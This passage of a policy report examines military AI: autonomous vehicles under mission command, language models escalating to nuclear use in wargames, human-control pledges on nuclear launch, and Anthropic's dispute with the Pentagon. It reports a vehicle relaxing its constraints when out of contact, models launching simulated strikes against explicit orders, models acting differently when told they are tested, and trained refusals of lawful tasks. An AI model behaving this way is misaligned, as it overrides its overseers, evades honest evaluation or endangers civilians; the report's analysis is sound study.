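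On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle tries to message the commander, but it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

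After telling this story, Hepworth and colleagues revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of machines against the principles of mission command.

| Principle | 2020 assessment | Revised assessment | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | It cannot trust the commander, though she has confidence in it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It uses a working model of the mission and its limits |
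| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | It weighs speed and concealment by the purpose it was given |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | It receives an aim and constraints and works out the details |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It goes round the tree |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It estimates the risks of each route |

The story makes the proposal easier to understand, but it is weak evidence for the new answers because its authors decided that the vehicle would succeed. They also cite recent progress in AI, which is a better reason to revise a 2020 assessment, but general progress doesn't establish that a machine will follow a commander's intent under fire.

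An evacuation is also an easy case. The commander and the wounded soldier want the same thing, arrival at the hospital is a clear test of success, and the vehicle never has to decide whom to attack. The reasoning behind the detour would look different in a strike. Suppose the drones at the river must ask before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house, and the tanks beside the farm start their engines while the radio is jammed. If the software applies the same reasoning, it will relax the limit to serve the larger purpose and fire without asking.

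A commander would therefore have to separate the limits a machine may relax from those it may never relax. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within assured bounds, but the vehicle in their story loosens its constraints when it loses contact, and they treat this as good initiative. If the vehicle were armed, this would probably break the French ethics committee's rule that commanders must approve any new framework.

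### Trust, shared understanding and punishment

Critics can object that mission command works because commanders trust their subordinates, share an understanding with them and can have them punished. A machine might follow orders well without meeting any of these conditions.

Hepworth and colleagues concede the point about mutual trust, but argue that one-way confidence in the machine can be enough if it is reliable and people keep overseeing it. A vehicle does not seem to need to trust its commander, as long as it reports bad news and requests help when it should.

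The commander's side is harder to replace. She trusts a good captain in situations neither of them has seen, because they have trained together and she knows what he cares about. Testing a system justifies confidence mainly in situations like those tested, but people may extend that confidence too far. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training has made it favour familiar signals. Soldiers take this for affection and treat the vehicle like a military dog.

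They answer "yes" on shared understanding but admit that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines. Nobody has properly measured, or even defined, the machine's understanding of people. A readback like the vehicle's offers some protection, as it did when Sherman restated Grant's purpose, but a language model can restate an order fluently and then carry it out badly.

A better check would be to ask what the machine would do if, for example, the tanks stayed put or refugees reached the bridge. The Pentagon could also test the contest's entrants with Shattuck and Woods's experiment on commander's intent, in which human company commanders did poorly.

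An army disciplines a captain partly so that he and others behave better next time. Software doesn't need punishment for this purpose, because engineers can retrain or withdraw it when it is faulty, and the correction can reach every copy, while no court martial can reform every officer. But punishment also places blame on someone who deserved it, such as a captain who ignored his orders, and software cannot bear that blame.

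Hepworth and colleagues deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. They argue that a chain of human decisions always precedes a machine's deployment, and they would hold people accountable through the military unit and its established controls, not only through one operator. This fairly answers the claim that no human was involved, but it does not settle Sparrow's worry about harm that nobody in the chain deserves blame for. Spreading accountability across a unit could also let everyone avoid it more easily.

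The objection is therefore stronger against meaningful human command as a legal standard than as a way of organising drones. Officers who direct large groups of machines will have to give them purposes and limits, whatever the arrangement is called. As a legal standard, meaningful human command would permit an order as vague as "destroy the enemy" unless lawmakers added limits on targets, area and time. With those limits, it would closely resemble the stricter kinds of human control it is meant to replace.

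### The distance from strategic decisions

The contest's published examples are tactical. They cover formations, waiting and reacting to a threat, and the evacuation story involves one vehicle and one patient. The organisers want coordination at "the fleet level", but a tactical decision is still tactical when it covers more drones.

The Pentagon has a separate, more ambitious project called Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes it as a key part of the AI strategy that the renamed department adopted in January. According to Manson, the strategy calls for AI agents in work ranging from campaign planning to targeting. If the Pentagon connected such agents to an Orchestrator, one program could turn a campaign's aim into orders and another could turn those orders into strikes. If the orders didn't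 fully capture the aim, the second program would still act on them, and an officer would review them first only if the designers had included that step.

Even that combination would start from an aim that people had chosen. An allocation program finds the way to hold the crossing that uses the fewest resources, but it cannot weigh the crossing against a village, an ally's support or a chance of peace unless somebody assigns a value to each. Language models can already write a fluent argument for one choice or another. Testing their judgement is much harder than testing an Orchestrator, because a commander knows by dawn whether the enemy crossed the river, while a government that trades the far bank for a ceasefire may not know for years whether it chose well.

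## Language models in simulated crises, and the rule that humans decide on nuclear launch

Strategic decisions require weighing a government's aims against what an adversary may do and how far the conflict could escalate. Nobody can safely test a language model's judgement of these in a real crisis, so researchers use wargames and written scenarios. Most nuclear-armed states have accepted that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

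### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first of these studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They invented eight countries with conflicting goals and, in each game, had a single language model make every country's decisions. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose actions for each country from a list of 27, which ran from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and a second model summarised the consequences. They tested five models in three opening situations (an invasion, a cyberattack, and no attack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games.

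Each action earned a score based on how far it escalated the conflict: −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for neutral actions, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear attack. The table gives the results for the games with no opening attack.

| Model | Average daily score per country | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 0.21% |
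| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 0.20% |

The score is a poor guide to danger because it adds up a model's actions. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score even though it launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 committed no violent acts but scored more than twice as high because it took about three times as many actions. The share of nuclear attacks is easier to interpret. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," had by far the highest share. Its developers had not yet trained this version of GPT-4 to follow instructions or avoid harm.

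The game had no human players, but Rivera and colleagues write that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames. They suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that focuses more on how states escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they did not test this explanation.

A short instruction can make a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the version with no opening attack, using a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling it to write private notes on de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear attacks from about six across ten games to none. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, they did not measure whether the countries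 still achieved their goals, and a country that gave way on everything would also have scored well.

### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison between language models and people. In the study, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis in which an American aircraft-carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advised the president on how to respond and on when a new AI-enabled weapon could fire. In the second half, the teams had to deal with China's reaction after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. The players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

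GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were also more likely than the experts to follow de-escalatory actions with aggressive ones. Of the expert teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first half, 65 per cent took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

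The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to have them argue. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the teams did. A government that used one of these models to predict how a foreign leader would behave might therefore have received much the same answer for any leader.

### Nuclear powers led by newer models

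In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a value, hidden from the models, from −95 for surrender, through 450 for a limited nuclear strike, to 1,000 for the full nuclear attack. At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of games. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played against itself.

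| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear strike or higher (450 or more) | Threat against cities or higher (850 or more) | Full nuclear attack (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures somewhat overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Two of the actions above 450 are threats, not strikes. The game also raised some nuclear-level moves by one to three steps at random, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached the full attack, at 1,000, twice, both times through these simulated accidents, while Gemini chose it once. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments, none of which has used them since 1945. Payne had no human players for comparison.

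No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available to it, even when losing. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no deadline and lost every one to the other two models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won 75 per cent of them. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadline, but acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, which is a reason to escalate even without a deadline.

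### Single decisions about nuclear weapons

Two studies from August 2026 replaced long games with single decisions, which are easier to repeat. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 76 crises. The models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was asking, posed every question five times, and added 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This produced about 380,000 answers.

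Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers in the crises recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some countries do threaten early use. They also have no expert answers to compare with the models' advice.

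The advice was often inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and three advisers each ask it once, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. None of them will know that it was the less common answer.

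In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a contest over a resource. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. The test varied whether the country was losing, tied or already winning, and each version was run 30 times in each of four languages.

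In English, five of the nine models launched in at least 79 per cent of runs in every situation, including when their side was winning. GPT-5.2 launched every time. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead.

### Aims, unstated limits and wording

A model can escalate and still follow its commander's intent, so these results do not by themselves show disobedience. In the Taiwan game, the president's intent was a ranked list of three priorities: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without these priorities. When given the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire until fired upon.

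The models may have been following the president's order of priorities, since shooting early can protect a crew from an attack. But it can also start a battle that kills more of the crew, and a good adviser would point that out. The human teams always had the priorities, so the experiment cannot show whether experts would have reacted to them as the models did.

Payne's models also largely followed their briefings. In one crisis, both leaders received a briefing saying that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose its full nuclear attack in this crisis. A government that issued such a briefing would have little basis for claiming that the model had misunderstood it.

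Touchent's test is closer to the problem of the weir in the river example, where a machine might contaminate a town's water because its commander had not thought to forbid it. The stated aim is to win, but almost any human adviser would take for granted that this does not permit killing a defenceless population when victory is already assured. Most of the models did not apply that limit reliably. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back without being told to and lost to opponents that exploited its restraint. A commander needs a machine that applies exactly the limits she would have set, and neither result comes close to that.

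Some models have apparently also launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's explicit orders, according to a 2025 study of 12 models summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, in which Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often increased such risks.

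Small changes in wording had large effects even when the order stayed the same. When the two sides in Touchent's contest were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but 17 per cent in Japanese. In the case where the model's side was already winning, Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, and the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason only in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent.

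Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and found that the model used more moral language when it reasoned in Japanese. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without the training data. The effect is limited to certain models, and those that nearly always launched in English did so in Japanese too. The jump from 40 to 93 per cent is more worrying for a commander, because an officer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

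### Whether the tests predict behaviour in a real crisis

Critics can object that the scenarios invite escalation, and some plainly do. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' escalation, and a side with enough territory won. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use. Touchent's contest was designed so that launching was always the winning move. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, so the effect of the design is easy to see by comparing that model's results.

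| Test | What the researchers counted | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% |
| Payne, games with a deadline | The same | 100% |
| Touchent, in English | Runs in which it launched | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that recommended nuclear use | Under 2% |

The figures differ mostly because the researchers built different aims, options and rewards into each test. The rows also measure different things, but the differences are too large for that to be the main explanation. None of the figures therefore estimates how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear war to a real government.

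The results are still concerning, because a government at war would also tell its software to win, and real crises have deadlines. The objection also applies less to the study by Rivera and colleagues, in which models escalated even when nobody had attacked, although the countries had conflicting goals from the start.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a game or a test. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent instead presented the decision as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals suggest that the game framing raised the launch rates.

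Telling a language model that it is being tested can make it less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered it for every model. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

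The sentence mentions human values, so the models may have taken it as a request to consider those values, and Chupilkin does not conclude that they were pretending. Still, the result is a reason for caution about approving a military system because it did well in an obvious safety test. A model may be more likely to launch when a scenario looks like a game and less likely when it looks like a safety test, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

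The results also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in the 2024 studies, and no simple trend predicts how the next one will behave. GPT-3.5 launched nuclear attacks in Rivera's games and GPT-4 did not, but in the Taiwan game the newer GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-4 to turn aggressive after a cautious start. Even closely related models differ. When the sides were level in Touchent's contest, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 33 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93 per cent. The finding that has held from 2024 to 2026 is that behaviour varies widely with the model and the set-up, so an army would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed models.

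### The commitments on nuclear launch

Payne remarks that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will stay in control of those decisions: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself, the first time that China and the United States had taken this position together. The 2022 promise is broader because "informing" a decision could include detecting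 an attack and preparing the options. Both are political commitments, with no inspections to check whether anyone keeps them.

States were more divided over a broader text, a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Both countries say that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That position is compatible with opposing the resolution, because command and communications involve far more software than the final decision does.

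In the US Congress, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed a law in 2023 to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 contains a similar ban, which would in effect stop the military from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also bar AI from using lethal force unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If lawmakers applied that condition to nuclear launch too, the nuclear ban would depend on the same undefined standard as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

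The House may not accept the Senate's approach. The House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

### A rule about a function

The rule on nuclear launch reserves the launch decision for humans, whatever the machine can do. It would apply both to a system that could plan a war better than any general and to a simple program that launched missiles whenever ten sensors detected an explosion. The old British definition and China's five characteristics would exempt the simple program because it does not understand intent and does not learn, even though a faulty sensor could cause it to kill millions of people.

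The rule that humans decide on nuclear launch is a type of control threshold, but it applies to a single act. Governments only have to name the people who may order a launch, which nuclear-armed states have already done for their own reasons. They do not have to agree on what counts as AI, predict how it will develop, measure how well a system understands its orders, or decide how much control is "meaningful" across thousands of different attacks.

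They also give up little by accepting the rule. A government has less need to launch nuclear weapons within seconds if some of them would survive an attack, whereas a navy that insisted on human approval for every shot at an incoming missile could lose a ship. Leaders also have a strong interest in keeping this decision for themselves. The same reasoning helps to explain why France could renounce weapons that change their own missions. It is harder to apply to drones or air defence, where armies see large advantages in letting the machine decide.

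A government that fears an attack on its leaders might still want automatic retaliation, because an enemy would gain less from killing them if it knew missiles would launch anyway. But the system would also launch if it mistakenly detected an attack, and nobody would have the authority to stop it. Governments can reduce the danger from an attack on their leaders by naming successors and protecting their communications, without letting software decide whether to launch.

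### Warning, targeting and advice

If the rule covers only the launch decision, software may still shape almost everything a leader knows when making that decision. Warning systems are the clearest example. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, false alarms will be about 100 times as common as real ones, and only about 1 per cent of alarms will be genuine. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 on a given day, about 91 per cent would be genuine.

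A leader therefore needs a sound estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. If one program raises the alarm and another has assessed the crisis, both the alarm and the estimate come from software. The leader may then personally give the launch order without any independent reason to believe that an attack is under way.

Software could also choose the targets and write the plans from which a leader selects. Like the officer who approves single strikes within a machine's plan, the leader could refuse every option without learning which others the software had left out. A plan to destroy a missile base might be much more dangerous than it looks if the base also houses the enemy's command centre, because the enemy could conclude that its leaders were the real target. The 2022 promise arguably requires people to control how such options are prepared, but the 2024 statement does not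 clearly require this.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, confirming the warning and reaching the leader use up part of that time. A leader with six minutes left can read a recommendation but can hardly check the evidence behind it. Automation bias could then lead them to accept the machine's advice, making the human decision a formality. If the model were as inconsistent as those that Jensen and colleagues tested, a second run might produce different advice, but the leader would not have time for one.

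The rule also does not cover conventional attacks that could lead to nuclear war. For example, an autonomous drone might destroy a radar that the enemy uses to detect nuclear missiles. The drone's commander might have wanted only to clear a path for aircraft, but the enemy could take the loss of the radar as the start of a nuclear attack. The enemy's leaders would then have to decide, with less information than before, whether to launch.

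## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company's limit on autonomous weapons

A company that makes an AI model can also restrict its military use through its terms of sale. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no limit except the law and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government could do so.

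### From a contract term to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon's terms always ruled out both uses, and that the Pentagon did not treat this as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on these two uses.

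In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without restrictions.

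On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

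### Reliability or principle

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that a better model would not remove. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he considered today's AI systems too unreliable to power them. He also said the weapons need oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, which suggests he did not think such weapons were wrong in themselves.

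The weapons limit is therefore conditional. Better models could meet the first condition, but they could not meet the second by themselves. Even a model that never mistook a grain lorry for a tank would still need someone to set its limits and take responsibility for its attacks. Unlike Amodei's objection, Human Rights Watch's objection on grounds of dignity would apply even to a perfect weapon.

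Some of the company's other statements make the weapons limit sound more like a principle. Anthropic told the California court that giving up its usage limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But these statements cover the surveillance and weapons limits together. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei based the weapons limit on what Claude could do and how it failed. A company can also hold, as a lasting principle, that it won't sell a product for a job the product can't do safely. Under that principle, the ban on this particular job would no longer apply once models could do it safely.

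Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. This definition is based on human control, but his main reason for Anthropic's limit is that Claude is not capable enough. The old British definition and China's list instead restrict machines for being too capable. As AI improves, more machines fall under the British and Chinese tests, and the case for Anthropic's limit weakens.

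Amodei did not specify how reliable a model must be or who would decide whether it was reliable enough. Even a modest standard would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a model attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, in conditions like those of the war in which it would be used. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new Claude model, because Anthropic replaces a deployed model with a newly trained one instead of updating it.

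### The entry in the drone contest

During the negotiations, Anthropic entered the Pentagon's contest for software that directs groups of drones from plain-language orders. People familiar with the entry told Bloomberg that Claude would translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate the drones. It would not target autonomously or make decisions about weapons, and a person could monitor the system and stop it. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The organisers did not select the company, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

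The research offer supports the view that the weapons limit is conditional. The rest of the entry indicates that Anthropic would let Claude interpret an order and direct the drones' movements, but would leave the choice of targets to a person or another system. As with OpenAI's translation role, this limit is hard to keep when an order is as broad as "deny the enemy this crossing", and coordinating the drones makes it harder. If Claude sends the armed drones to the farm where the tanks are parked and leaves none at the bridge, it has decided which tanks they can attack, even if an officer approves each shot.

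Anthropic's role would therefore have been larger than the one planned for OpenAI. To keep its limit on autonomous weapons clear, Anthropic would have needed a person to choose the targets before Claude allocated the drones.

### OpenAI's terms and "any lawful use"

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The contract clause it publishes is narrower, allowing the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. If neither law nor policy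 requires human control of a weapon, the clause does not forbid using OpenAI's system to direct it.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. It runs them only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. Keeping the models in the cloud is a strong safeguard against their use in a drone that must fight with its radio jammed. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to drones while the link works, much like the command software that CSIS wants the directive to cover. OpenAI would then depend on its safety software and staff to notice this use.

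OpenAI also says that its contract preserves the current laws and policies on autonomous weapons, so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* The published clause gives the directive's date, January 2023, only in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control has no date, so a revised directive could arguably change what that sentence forbids. The White House ordered such a revision three months later.

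The table applies the three sets of terms to a model used at the river crossing. It is an interpretation of the published wording, because Anthropic's full contract is not public.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's contract | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It interprets the order, and an officer chooses every target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It chooses targets while an officer watches and can stop it | Unclear, because a person still has a role | Forbidden only if law or policy requires more control | Allowed if lawful |
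| It runs on the drones and chooses targets with the radio jammed | Forbidden | Ruled out by cloud-only delivery | Allowed if lawful |

The second row matters most for machines that act on a commander's intent. The American directive classes such a system as autonomous even though a person supervises it, but Amodei's definition covers only weapons that operate without any human involvement. His limit may therefore rule out fewer weapons than the phrase "autonomous weapons" suggests.

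Under the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, only the law and the department's own policy would restrict how it used Claude. Since states disagree about what the law requires, the department would largely set the standard for itself. The demand does not mean that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in autonomous weapons. A source told Axios that another company, xAI, had agreed to all lawful use at any level of classification (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

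### The government's case and the company's

The government's main argument is that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, gave Pirate Wires the example of hundreds of drones, too many for people to fight off, attacking a base at night while its troops sleep. He also said Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. If his account is right, that arrangement would be useless to a base under attack.

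Michael's second argument was about security. In a memo of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had questioned a use of its technology during active operations. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use Michael had referred to.

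The evidence in the case undermines the government's claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

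The security argument is stronger when it rests on Claude's training rather than on sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm, so the model might refuse a lawful task without anyone at the company intervening. A commander could reasonably want a model that would not refuse. However, a clause allowing any lawful use would not remove a tendency produced by training. The Pentagon would have to test for it or ask for a differently trained model.

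Anthropic argues that a maker knows its model's limits better than a buyer does. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how Claude behaves and fails, and were not meant to second-guess military operations. The Pentagon can answer that it knows its weapons and battlefields better, and runs its own tests. Each is right about its own subject, and judging whether a model is safe in a weapon requires both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's knowledge gives it good reason to warn the Pentagon and to refuse a sale, but is a weaker reason to give the company a say in individual operations, which Amodei said it did not want.

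A supplier's limit is also hard to enforce. The restrictions on the Pentagon were only contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. The limit applies only to one company's products, and the company can change it on its own. A government that dislikes the limit can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did.

### The two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it addresses covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She noted that Michael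 had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and the claims against some of the agencies.

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation. In April it declined to suspend that designation while the case continued, citing the war then under way, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform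 as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The courts differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law at issue in Washington covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive and about whether Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond. Lin concluded that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

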